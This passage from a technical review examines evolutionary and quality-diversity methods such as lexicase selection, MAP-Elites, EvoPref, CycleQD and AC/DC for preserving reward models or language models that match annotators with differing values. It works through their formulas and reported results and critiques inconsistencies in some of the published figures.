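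Lexicase needs more again, because a specialist has to be chosen in every generation. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives*, use this formula for the probability that a type of solution survives:

(1 − (1 − P)^S)^G.

P is the chance that one selection picks the specialist type, S is the number of selections per generation, and G is the number of generations. The term (1 − P)^S is the chance that the type is never picked in a generation, and even a tiny chance of this adds up over many generations. If each test case were one annotator's accuracy score, and only the specialist for that annotator's group did best on it, P would equal the group's share p.

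The table gives the smallest population that meets each standard:

| Group's share | Shared credit, lowest earner deleted | Random deletion, 95% chance of a specialist at any one time | Lexicase, 95% chance of surviving 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| 5% | 21 | 59 | 193 |
| 1% | 101 | 299 | 983 |

These numbers are small for linear heads, but not for LoRA adapters, which take far more compute to test. They also apply only if the specialist already exists.

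The lexicase formula fits earlier results well. In an experiment with 100 conflicting objectives, a population of 512 and 50,000 generations, lexicase kept top specialists for about 40 objectives. Shahbandegan and Dolson calculate that a specialist competing with about 46 types would have an even chance of surviving all 50,000 generations. Sorting members into fronts, as NSGA-II does, kept them for about 90 objectives. Lexicase still has an advantage with hundreds of objectives that only partly conflict. La Cava and colleagues point out that sorting into fronts no longer works well in that case, because hardly any member dominates another.

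Lexicase also loses compromises. Shahbandegan and Dolson give the example of choosing a car by quality and cost, where lexicase would select only the best car or the cheapest one. A compromise reward model would survive only if some annotators held moderate views and it predicted their choices best. That seems acceptable for matching each person with a model, but it would be a drawback for a developer who also wanted one model that everyone could tolerate.

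Another weakness appears when scores are continuous, because two reward models rarely have exactly the same accuracy. The first annotator in the order then usually decides the outcome alone, and a model can be selected for matching that person's careless choices. A variant called epsilon-lexicase keeps every model that scores within a small margin of the best. But in Shahbandegan and Dolson's simulations, the margin made it harder to reach the best specialists when objectives conflicted strongly. Adjusting the margin to the spread of scores in each generation recovered much of the loss.

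### When the majority's data appears many times

Duplicating a test case makes lexicase selection more likely to choose the specialists that solve it. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) explain this in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* with six cases: a, a, b, b, c and d. Case a comes first a third of the time and case c a sixth, so specialists on case a have twice as many chances to be selected as specialists on case c.

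The researchers measured the effect on an artificial problem with 100 traits, in which each member can score on only one trait at a time. They tried populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 and ran each setting 50 times. Every run had a budget of 1.5 billion test-case evaluations, so larger populations got fewer generations. Without duplicates, populations of 5,000 perfected specialists for all 100 traits in every run, and smaller populations perfected fewer. Adding 100 or 200 randomly chosen duplicates reduced the number of perfected specialists, but 5,000 remained the best size.

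With 400 duplicate test cases, populations of 5,000 did worse than populations of 1,000 or 500. The large populations still kept a specialist for nearly every trait, but the extra test cases used up so much of the budget that the search ran for only 600 generations, too few to perfect the specialists. A search over reward models could likewise keep a minority's model alive without ever making it accurate.

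Preference data can be imbalanced in this way even without exact copies. Suppose each member of group A judges three times as many comparisons as each member of group B. Group B is still 30% of the people but makes only 30/(210 + 30), or 12.5%, of the comparisons. Under shared credit, B would have two or three of 20 places instead of six, and the smallest archive that could keep a B specialist would grow from 4 to 9. The population would have to grow from 28 to 74 for lexicase to keep a B specialist for 1,000 generations with 95% probability.

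Weighting can undo this. In M2N2's formula, the developer can set the capacity c_j of each A comparison to one third. In lexicase, the developer can draw a random annotator and then one of that person's comparisons, instead of drawing from all comparisons. Both methods give each person equal influence and require annotator identities but not group labels.

Even when every person has equal influence, a very small group gets no place in the archive. A 1% group would need more than 5% of the total credit to hold one place in an archive of 20, so each of its comparisons would have to count more than five times as much as everyone else's. This weighting requires knowing who belongs to the group, and it magnifies the group's errors. In a sample of 1,000 people, the group's ten annotators would have the influence of about 53, and the search could fit their individual quirks.

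### Credit for mistakes

People sometimes choose against their own values by mistake, and shared credit can reward a model for predicting those mistakes. Suppose everyone has the same values but chooses against them 20% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the repeat test described earlier. Twenty models that capture those values perfectly would split the credit for 80 of every 100 comparisons and earn 4 points each. A new model with every ranking reversed would earn all the credit for the other 20. The archive would settle at 16 correct models and 4 reversed ones, and the reversed models would represent nobody's values. Lexicase selection would produce much the same result, since a mistaken choice would come first in a fifth of its selections. This problem is hard to see on MNIST because its labels are almost all correct and a wrong answer can be any of nine digits.

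The problem arises because the rule rewards union coverage when it credits single comparisons. The members' credits add up to the number of data points that at least one member gets right. A developer could instead treat each annotator as one data point and give credit only to members that predict at least 75% of that person's choices. The total credit would then reflect annotator coverage on the training data. The reversed model would get almost no credit, because hardly anyone chooses against their own values that often.

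Lucky matches are a problem here, as they are when measuring annotator coverage. With 20 comparisons per person, a head that guesses at random reaches the 75% threshold for about 2% of people. It would share most of that credit with better members, so it would earn far less than a real specialist. With only six comparisons per person, it would reach the threshold for about 11% of people.

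## Experiments that search over reward functions

The selection rules in the previous section came from experiments on images, programming exercises and artificial test problems. Other researchers have evolved reward functions, or learned one from examples while building an archive. Their results are more relevant to whether a search could find reward functions that suit different people.

### Inventing games

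In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represented a person's goal as a program that tracks what a player does and returns a score. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. They left out games that needed too much subjective interpretation, so the collection lacks goals that are hard to express as code.

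To judge new games, they described each program with 89 features, such as whether it uses every object it names and whether real players had ever done what it asks. For each human game they made 1,024 corrupted copies by replacing a random part of the program with random code. They then learned a weight for each feature by minimising

−log [ e^(f(g⁺)) / (e^(f(g⁺)) + Σ_k e^(f(g_k⁻))) ].

Here f is the weighted sum of a program's features, g⁺ is a human game and the g_k⁻ are corrupted games. When there is only one corrupted game, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the human game as the winner. The resulting quality score measures how much a program resembles something a person would invent, but not who would enjoy it.

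The search used MAP-Elites. Each game had one to four elements, and the axes were the number of elements of each of nine kinds, such as throwing a ball into a bin. Elements that matched none of these counted as a tenth kind. This gives 10 possible combinations for games with one element, 55 for two, 220 for three and 715 for four. A further axis, for whether the player has to set up the room first, doubles the total to 2,000 cells. The 98 human games fell into only 47 of them.

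An earlier version of the axes compared the text of the elements, and the search exploited this by producing elements with different wording but much the same meaning. A search over reward models could similarly produce models with different weights but much the same rankings if its descriptor measured differences in weights instead of rankings.

The search started from random programs and tried about six million candidates. It filled all 2,000 cells with games that passed basic checks for coherence. Of these, 1,889 had a higher quality score than the lowest-scoring human game, and 1,000 scored higher than the median human game. Drawing the same number of programs at random filled few cells, and the games were worse. Evolution was useful here, where there was no gradient to follow towards better programs.

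### How people rated the evolved games

A hundred other people rated 30 human games, 30 evolved games from the same cells, and 30 evolved games from cells with no human example. They didn't know which were which. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Human games | Evolved, same cells | Evolved, cells with no human game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
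| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Raters saw no significant difference between human games and evolved games from the same cells. The evolved games weren't copies of the human ones, since in the median pair only 18% of the recorded play that satisfied part of either game satisfied part of both.

Evolved games from the other cells were significantly harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. This comparison probably overstates their quality, because Davidson and colleagues had dropped the ten with the lowest quality scores. Many of the games combined elements that made sense separately but didn't form a coherent game. The quality score was trained on games in 47 cells, and it poorly predicted how people would judge games elsewhere. If reward models behave similarly, an archive's members will be least reliable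 for combinations of values that no annotator in the data holds.

The quality score also favoured common games. Its top scores went to simple ball-throwing games, the most frequent type in the data, and games with higher scores tended to get lower creativity ratings. MAP-Elites compares games only within the same cell, so the bias affected only which game won each cell. The more conventional game still tended to win, much as pooled accuracy favours the majority's reward model.

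Raters disagreed a great deal about which games were fun. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.12 for fun and 0.15 for human-likeness. Each person rated only nine games, so these figures can't separate lasting differences in taste from careless ratings. The study compared average ratings and did not test whether each person could find a game in the archive that suited them. The raters' preferences also didn't conflict, since someone can enjoy a throwing game without thinking it is wrong to build a tower.

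One check is relevant to people missing from the data. The researchers left out 20 games, relearned the quality score from the other 78, and ran the search again. The new archive's games were about as good as before, including those in the cells of the omitted games. But the researchers judged the new games by computer measures and didn't ask the people who had invented the omitted ones.

### Learning a reward from four demonstrations

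Imitation learning infers a reward from recorded examples of good behaviour. *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) and the related *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combine it with quality-diversity search. In both papers, the researchers taught three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, to move forward in many different ways. The archive held policies, arranged on a 50-by-50 grid by how much of the time each of two legs touched the ground. The grid had 2,500 cells, but the researchers supplied only four demonstrations for each robot.

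Their starting point was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour. If D is the discriminator's estimate that an action came from a demonstration, the policy receives the reward

−log(1 − D).

An action that resembles the demonstrations, with D = 0.9, earns a reward of 2.30. If a robot hops skilfully on its left leg but none of the four demonstrations includes hopping, the discriminator might give D = 0.1, for a reward of only 0.11. Unfamiliar behaviour therefore earns little reward even when it is skilful, and training pulls policies back towards the four demonstrated gaits. Yu and colleagues call this a behaviour-overfitted reward.

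Wan and colleagues counter it with a curiosity bonus. If an episode's descriptor falls in an empty cell, every step earns an extra 2 points. The hop then earns 2.11 per step, almost as much as a demonstrated gait. Once a policy fills the cell, the bonus there drops to zero and the hop earns 0.11 again. The bonus rewards reaching new cells but gives no information about what a good policy in them would look like.

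The researchers added the bonus to GAIL and to two variants, VAIL and DiffAIL. The table gives average QD scores in millions over three runs, calculated with the robots' true reward:

| Reward used in training | Humanoid QD score | Humanoid cells filled | HalfCheetah QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 7.38 | 62% | 6.54 |
| GAIL | 1.86 | 82% | 2.02 |
| GAIL with bonus | 5.31 | 98% | 2.64 |
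| VAIL | 5.09 | 66% | 3.62 |
| VAIL with bonus | 7.26 | 98% | 3.78 |
| DiffAIL | 3.56 | 76% | 4.02 |
| DiffAIL with bonus | 8.92 | 93% | 3.99 |

On Humanoid, the bonus raised GAIL's score by 185%, and DiffAIL with the bonus scored about 20% higher than training on the true reward. Across the three robots and three methods, the bonus improved scores in seven of nine comparisons, and five of those improvements were significant. It had little effect on HalfCheetah, where even the best learned reward led to scores far below those from the true reward.

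Better exploration probably explains the win over the true reward. When Wan and colleagues gave the true reward the same bonus on Humanoid, it beat every learned reward on every metric except cell coverage. The extra coverage could also come with a lower top score. GAIL's best HalfCheetah policy scored 5,115 without the bonus and 2,770 with it.

### Making the reward depend on the niche

Yu and colleagues also used an exploration bonus, but theirs never disappears. Each step earns 1/(1 + p), where p is the share of all earlier steps with the same kind of foot contact. A step with a new kind of contact earns 1, and one whose kind accounts for half of the earlier steps earns 0.67.

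The discriminator also receives the foot contact as an input, so it can score different gaits differently. It works on compressed descriptions of the robot's states and actions, and estimates the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrations and the policy's behaviour. This distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. The design is meant to steady GAIL's training, which is often unstable because the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other.

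On Humanoid, the full method had a QD score of 6.40 million. The score fell to 3.26 million without the Wasserstein distance, 3.54 million without the bonus, and 4.97 million without the foot-contact input. Removing both the bonus and the foot-contact input gave 3.98 million, slightly better than removing the bonus alone. Giving the discriminator gait information therefore seems to help mainly when something else pushes the search towards new gaits.

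The full method's score was 12% above the 5.71 million that Yu and colleagues report for the true reward. But Wan and colleagues measured 7.38 million for the true reward on the same robot, with a standard deviation of 2.37 million between runs, so the 12% lead could easily be due to chance.

A reward that depends on the niche is attractive for value disagreement, because people with different values need different standards. These experiments don't test it on people with different aims, because all the demonstrations came from policies that moved differently but were trained on the same true reward. If two of the four demonstrators had run backwards, the discriminator would have learned to reward both directions. The foot-contact input might not have distinguished the two directions, since a robot can run forwards and backwards with the same pattern of contact.

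The archive also depended on the true reward, which nobody has for human values. Wan and colleagues trained policies on the learned reward but used the true reward to decide which policies to store. In early tests that used the learned reward for both, performance fell significantly. They attribute this drop to the learned reward changing during training, which lets errors accumulate in the archive. A search over reward models would have to use annotators' noisy comparisons to decide which models to store.

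The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. With GAIL and the curiosity bonus on Humanoid, four varied demonstrations gave a QD score of 5.70 million and ten gave 5.82 million. Four demonstrations chosen only for high scores gave 4.07 million, less than the 4.95 million from a single demonstration. By analogy, recruiting annotators with different views may help a search more than recruiting many who agree, though nobody has tested this with reward models.

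### Evolving reward code from human comparisons

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) uses people's comparisons to evolve reward functions. The language model GPT-4 writes a population of reward functions as Python programs, for example to teach a simulated car to drive. The method trains a policy on each program, and people watch pairs of video clips and pick the better driver. They also tick boxes for what they liked or what needs work. GPT-4 uses this feedback to change one part of a program or combine parts of two.

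The method then pools everyone's choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, so it has the same problem with a 70/30 split. If 70% of raters prefer a cautious driver to a fast one, the cautious driver's rating settles about 147 points higher. Hazra and colleagues maintain variety by dividing the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. But they assign programs to islands at random and return only the highest-rated policy. They prefer comparisons to numerical scores partly because comparisons reduce individual bias, whereas a search for value disagreement would need to preserve individual differences.

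A developer could adapt the method by giving each group of raters its own island and its own ratings. This would require knowing the groups, and it would take a lot of computation, because people can't judge a reward program until a policy has trained on it. For chatbots, a developer can test a reward model on stored comparisons without training a policy first.

More recent searches over reward code keep variety for other purposes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a MAP-Elites archive whose axes are the length of the reward code and the amount of information the agent observes. Two programs of different lengths can reward the same behaviour, so this grid wouldn't separate people's values. Each run tests only 30 candidates and fills about 15 to 20 cells.

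*WATERFALL* (2026) comes closer to representing different outlooks by giving the model that writes the rewards one of ten fixed personas, such as a cautious designer or one who favours exploration. This is a way to generate varied candidates, but the personas are invented, so the results don't show that any candidate matches a real person's outlook. *R^2E* (2026) keeps only the five reward functions with the best task performance, so it does nothing to keep specialised ones that score lower.

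### Evolving written rubrics

A reward function can also be a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies to each response. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived rubrics from preference data and gave them to an 8-billion-parameter judge. The judge scored 80.9% and 88.3% on two reward-model benchmarks, compared with 78.2% and 82.6% for a trained reward model of the same size. A search could therefore evolve text instead of weights and produce competitive reward models. People could also read a rubric and say whether it expresses their values, which they can't do with a list of 2,048 weights.

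Current methods mostly look for rubrics that fit everyone's preferences. For each comparison, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) asks a model to write five rubrics that explain why the annotator preferred the winner. It then groups related criteria into one compact set. If one annotator chose a full explanation and another a short answer, the rubrics written before grouping could record both reasons. A quality-diversity search could keep these rubrics in separate cells instead of combining them.

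*EvoLM* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that lead a judge to the recorded preference. Suppose a rubric earns 1 point when the judge picks the recorded winner and 0 otherwise. In the 70/30 example, a rubric favouring full explanations would earn 0.7 on average and one favouring short answers 0.3. Training would therefore push the model towards the majority's rubric, even though it could write either.

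Variety can also decline when a method keeps adding criteria. In *EvoRubric* (2026), three annotators checked the rubrics for 20 medical prompts during training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of criteria that were valid, distinct and new fell from 89% to 75% over four rounds. The final pool still held 118 such criteria, so the drop may reflect accumulating duplicates more than a loss of ideas. However, the annotators checked medical validity, and a criterion can be medically valid without reflecting any disagreement between patients or doctors about what matters.

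## Experiments that evolve populations of language models

A search can evolve language models instead of reward functions, and each person can then pick the model whose responses they like best. The closest published experiment is *EvoPref*, which evolves LoRA adapters and reports that they cover more preferences than ordinary training does. CycleQD and AC/DC evolve language models with different skills.

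### How EvoPref works

EvoPref starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion weights, which stay frozen. It evolves 32 adapters of rank 16 for 50 generations. Each adapter has about 6.8 million weights, which start at small random values. Every generation has five steps:

1. Draw 256 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and have every adapter respond to them.
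2. Score each adapter from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.
3. Place each adapter in an archive that divides each score into ten ranges, which makes 1,000 cells. A newcomer replaces a cell's occupant only if it dominates it.
4. Choose parents from the current adapters with NSGA-II. When two adapters compete, the one in the better front wins, and crowding distance breaks ties.
5. Make 32 new adapters by adding random noise to the parents. With a probability of 30%, also blend the result with an adapter from the archive.

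Every ten generations, the search increases the noise if more than a fifth of the new adapters improved on their parents, and reduces it if fewer did.

Blending adapters takes some care. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product BA, and averaging two such products can double the rank. EvoPref therefore averages the factors separately, with γ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7:

A′ = γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₂ and B′ = γB₁ + (1 − γ)B₂.

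This keeps the rank at 16, but the new adapter's effect is not an average of its parents' effects. Multiplying out gives

B′A′ = γ²B₁A₁ + (1 − γ)²B₂A₂ + γ(1 − γ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

With γ = 0.5, the child keeps a quarter of each parent's change and gains two mixed terms that appear in neither parent. The parents can even cancel out completely. Reversing the sign of both factors does not change an adapter's effect, because (−B)(−A) = BA, but an equal blend of an adapter and its reversed copy is zero. Adapters with a recent common ancestor have similar factors, so they should blend better than unrelated ones.

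### The reported results

The researchers ran each method 30 times with the same computing budget. DPO and ORPO train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The other methods are evolutionary. The table gives medians:

| Method | Result | Coverage | Collapse rate | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One model | 67.1% | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| ORPO | One model | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
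| CMA-ES | One model | 72.5% | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | Set of models | 76.9% | 15.5% | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | Set of models | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | Set of models | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% |

EvoPref performs best on coverage, collapse rate and RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments, though its lead on RewardBench is small. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. The collapse rate is the share of prompts that get formulaic responses, defined as those more than 90% similar to a template. On 500 real user queries that the search had not used, EvoPref covered 79.8% of clusters and ORPO covered 67.1%.

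The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.5% |
| Without blending | 79.0% |
| Without the archive | 71.2% |
| Without crowding distance | 70.0% |
| 8 adapters instead of 32 | 75.1% |
| 64 adapters instead of 32 | 84.2% |
| Random search | 68.8% |

The archive and crowding distance, the two parts meant to preserve variety, mattered most. The final archives held 187 adapters on average. Some scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored 0.72 for helpfulness and above 0.95 for harmlessness. People disagree about this trade-off, so someone who wants direct answers could choose a different adapter from someone who wants caution.

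### What the coverage figure counts

EvoPref's 50 clusters are groups of prompts, not people. If 70% of annotators prefer the long answer in every cluster, a model that always gives the long answer is 70% accurate everywhere. It clears the 60% threshold in all 50 clusters, so its coverage is 100%, although it never gives the other 30% what they want. Coverage therefore measures how many topics a method handles acceptably, and it can't detect when a model ignores a minority's preferences.

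It is also unclear how the researchers scored a whole archive. They may have used a form of union coverage, counting a cluster as covered when any adapter passed the threshold. They chose a 60% threshold because it is significantly better than guessing at the 5% level, so a model that guesses passes about 5% of clusters. With 32 independent guessers, at least one would pass in 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of clusters. With 187, almost every cluster would count as covered. Under union coverage, comparing an archive with a single DPO model would therefore be badly unfair. If they instead scored one chosen adapter or averaged over the archive, the comparison would be fairer, but it wouldn't measure what the adapters cover together.

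The reported figures don't settle the question. With 50 clusters, each run's coverage should be a multiple of two percentage points, so the median of 30 runs should be a whole percentage. Most of the medians, including DPO's 67.1%, are not. The researchers must have weighted the clusters or averaged several evaluations, but they don't describe doing either.

Evolution has a much smaller advantage among methods that return one model, where CMA-ES covers 72.5% of clusters and ORPO covers 70.0%. The methods that return sets do better, and EvoPref, which returns the largest set, does best. Set size can't be the whole explanation, because EvoPref without its archive covers only 71.2%, even though it should still return up to 32 adapters.

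Random search draws adapters at random and keeps the one with the best weighted score. It covers 68.8% of clusters, more than DPO. Small random changes probably leave Mistral-7B-Instruct much as it was, so the original model may already cover nearly 70%. The results don't include the original model, so they don't show how much of any method's coverage comes from training.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) found that random changes to a pretrained model's weights produce versions with different strengths, and proposed testing many versions and combining the best. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores, which matched or beat changing the weights on most reasoning tasks. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can produce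 the gains, even if there are no specialized models near the original weights. EvoPref needs a similar control that samples the frozen model with different random biases. If this produced as much variety as the adapters, the adapters' differences would be weak evidence of distinct values.

### One scorer for everyone

EvoPref evaluates its adapters with automatic scorers, not human judges. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores helpfulness, Llama Guard classifies responses as safe or unsafe, and honesty is measured as accuracy on 100 fixed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that automatic scorers capture people's preferences imperfectly and that human evaluation would strengthen their claims.

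For value disagreement, the larger problem is that the same scorers rate every adapter, so the archive can't represent different ideas of what is helpful. If 30% of people find short answers more helpful but the OpenAssistant reward model gives long ones higher scores, the search may keep an adapter that writes short answers, but it will rate that adapter as less helpful.

Measurement noise also affects the archive. An honesty score based on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, half the width of a cell. Each generation uses new prompts, and the published algorithm does not retest adapters already in the archive. An adapter that did well on an easy batch can therefore keep its cell when a better adapter is tested on a harder batch.

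### Figures that do not fit together

The researchers offer a formula to explain why an archive should find many kinds of preference, which they call modes:

expected share of modes found ≥ 1 − e^(−μT / (gᵐc)).

Here μ is the number of adapters, T the number of generations, gᵐ the number of cells and c the average number of cells per mode. They put c at about 4 and state that the formula predicts about 80% coverage, close to what they observed. With their settings, μT is 32 × 50 = 1,600 and gᵐc is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000, so the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. Leaving out c gives 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80%.

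The formula also looks wrong. A mode that takes up more cells should be easier to find, so c belongs in the numerator, which would give 99.8%. Both versions assume that new adapters land in random cells. If they did, 1,600 adapters would fill about 800 of the 1,000 cells, but the real archives filled 187. The agreement between prediction and result is therefore not evidence for the theory.

The description of the archives doesn't fit the grid either. Supposedly, 64 of the 187 adapters (about 34%) scored above 0.82 for helpfulness and between 0.75 and 0.85 for harmlessness. That region spans two ranges of helpfulness, two of harmlessness and at most ten of honesty, so it has at most 40 cells, which is too few for 64 adapters at one per cell.

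A different account of EvoPref appears in *The Deterministic Horizon*, the 2026 doctoral thesis of Dongxin Guo, the paper's first author. Siu Ming Yiu, another of the paper's authors, supervised it. The thesis uses the same name for a substantially different experiment:

| | Paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
| Comparisons | 170,000 | 52,000 |
| Objectives | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | Reward, distance from the most similar adapter |
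| Generations | 50 | 200 |
| Crossover | Blends two adapters | Swaps half of their blocks |
| Grid | 1,000 cells, by score | 75 cells, by kind of response |
| Adapters returned | 187 on average | 28 |
| EvoPref's coverage | 82.5% of prompt clusters | 81.7% of cells |
| DPO's coverage | 67.1% | 34.7% |

The two coverage figures are almost equal but measure different things. The thesis reports coverage of 81.7% of 75 cells, or about 61 cells. That is more than twice the number of adapters, and a single DPO model covers 26 cells. Coverage in the thesis must therefore be the share of cells that a model's responses reach, which measures variety in the text.

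The thesis includes a comparison that the paper lacks, in which 28 DPO models trained from different random seeds cover 54.3% of the cells and a variant called Group DPO covers 68.4%. If these figures are right, the search produces more varied text than the same number of ordinary models. Evolution may not explain the whole difference, however, because the adapters may have started from DPO training. A figure caption describes them that way, while the thesis's text describes them as starting with random weights.

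Guo may have run two separate experiments, but the thesis does not explain how they are related. Until someone reproduces one of them, EvoPref is better evidence that searching over adapters is feasible than that the search covers what people want.

### CycleQD: each skill takes a turn

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024), Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues evolve whole language models to write code, query databases and operate a computer through its command line. In the post *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity*, Sakana AI, the company behind the method, compares the models to students with grades in several subjects. The search tries to improve one skill at a time, and a model's scores on the other skills determine its cell.

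The method keeps one archive per skill. In the coding archive, a model's database and operating-system scores determine its cell, and its coding score determines whether it keeps the place. Each archive has 15 ranges per axis, or 225 cells. The search starts with three experts, each a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned for one skill. It then runs for 1,200 generations:

1. Move to the next archive in the rotation and pick two parents from it.
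2. Merge them into a new model.
3. Mutate the new model.
4. Measure its three scores and offer it to all three archives.

To merge two models, CycleQD subtracts the original Llama weights from each parent. The differences are called task vectors, τ₁ and τ₂. The new model's weights are

θ_base + wτ₁ + (1 − w)τ₂,

where w is random and can be negative or greater than one. Merging alone can produce only combinations of the three experts. Mutation gets round this limit by splitting each matrix of the merged task vector into its main components, with a technique called singular value decomposition, and rescaling each component at random.

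The kind of mutation affected the final model's average score. With no mutation, the score was 49.4. Adding ordinary random noise, as EvoPref does, lowered it to 48.5, while rescaling components raised it to 51.7. This fits the earlier example of linear heads, where a random change in thousands of dimensions rarely pointed in a useful direction.

At the end, Kuroki and colleagues take the best model from each archive and merge the three into one. The scores they report belong to this single model:

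| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| One model trained on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Merge tuned by NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
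| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

The merged model scores higher than the 47.7 average that would come from choosing the best expert for each task. Merging can make skills reinforce each other in this way, but not conflicting values. An equal merge of the pure A and B heads would agree with each group 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the right specialist.

The archives are more relevant to value disagreement than the merged model. If annotator groups replaced the skills, each group would have an archive with its own agreement as the quality score. The best model for a small group would then keep its place until a better one for that group arrived, however many people disagreed. In the skills experiment, rotating the skill used as the quality score also helped. It led to an average of 49.4, compared with 47.6 for three separate searches, each with a fixed quality score and the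 same total budget. Like NSGA-II, this approach requires someone to label the groups.

CycleQD's way of choosing parents would work against specialists. It rescales a model's score on each task to between a low and a high value, then multiplies the results. If those values were 0.5 and 1, a model best at one task and worst at the other two would get 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model best at everything would get 1, so the search would choose it four times as often. That suits a developer who wants one capable model, but a search for value specialists should choose parents by how well they serve a single group.

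Merging also works poorly when the parents are too different. Kuroki and colleagues merged six pairs of image-segmentation models, which outline objects such as leaves or skin lesions. Three pairs kept more than 90% of the original experts' performance, but the worst kept 62%. Merged models tended to perform better when the experts' weight changes were more similar (a correlation of 0.83). If training on opposing values makes models' weight changes very different, merging them may produce a model that serves neither side well. The researchers suggest keeping experts similar during fine-tuning, but this might also weaken the differences that a value archive is meant to preserve.

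### AC/DC: the tasks evolve too

CycleQD needs a fixed list of skills. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) removes that requirement with AC/DC, which evolves models and tasks together. The models evolve by merging and mutation, much as in CycleQD. A large language model writes the tasks, each with an answer and a program that checks it. It also writes harder versions of tasks that are easy for the current models, easier versions of tasks that are hard for them, and new variants. Other steps discard tasks that resemble earlier ones and replace tasks that no model can solve.

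AC/DC describes each model by a list of the tasks it passes and fails, called a skill vector, instead of placing it in a grid. For each model, it finds the models that score better overall, picks the few with the most similar skill vectors, and averages the distances between their vectors and the model's own. The models with the largest average distances survive, and the best model always does. A weaker model can therefore survive by succeeding on different tasks from the stronger ones.

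A reward model's list of right and wrong predictions could serve the same purpose. In the two-group example, suppose the pure A head is already stored. A near-copy that disagrees with it on 5% of comparisons is 0.05 away from it, while the pure B head is 0.5 away. The search therefore keeps the B head and discards the copy, without using group labels. But a head with random preferences is also about 0.5 away from both the A and B heads, so the search is as likely to keep it as the B head. AC/DC removes models that write incoherent text, but this filter wouldn't remove a fluent model with arbitrary preferences.

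After the search, Dai and colleagues chose the three or eight models that together solved the most generated tasks. They tested these on standard benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Coverage here is union coverage, counted over benchmark questions. The table gives AC/DC's lead in percentage points:

| Model family | 3 models, against 3 hand-picked experts | 3 models, against 3 samples from one model | 8 models, against 8 samples from one model | 8 models, against 1 answer from a larger model |
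|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +2.06 | −0.45 | −1.04 | +8.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.40 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +9.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.21 | +0.49 | +1.54 | +9.48 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.69 | +9.35 | +7.04 | +12.69 |
| Average | +3.99 | +2.45 | +2.04 | +10.19 |

The comparison with repeated samples is the most informative because both sides get the same number of attempts. Eight evolved models beat one answer from a larger model by 10.19 points, but they beat eight answers from one ordinary small model by only 2.04. About eight of the ten points therefore come from having more attempts. DeepSeek accounts for most of the remaining gain, since the average lead over eight samples is 0.37 points without it.

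Evolution improved on other ways of building a set of models. In a separate comparison, eight AC/DC models covered 69.0% of questions, compared with 65.4% for CycleQD, even though CycleQD had optimised for the benchmarks and AC/DC had not. Evolving the tasks added 3.6 points over using a fixed set of generated tasks. Some models also specialised, including one that solved chemistry questions no other model in the set could.

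Covering a question is easier than knowing which answer to use. When Dai and colleagues had to select one of the eight answers, the lead over the larger model almost disappeared, averaging 0.75 points across the four families. (The paper reports an average of −0.25, which doesn't match its four rows.) Against GPT-4o, a 2.99-point lead in coverage became a 7.17-point deficit. When the answers depend on values, people could make the selection themselves by choosing a model and keeping it, and annotator coverage tests whether that would work.

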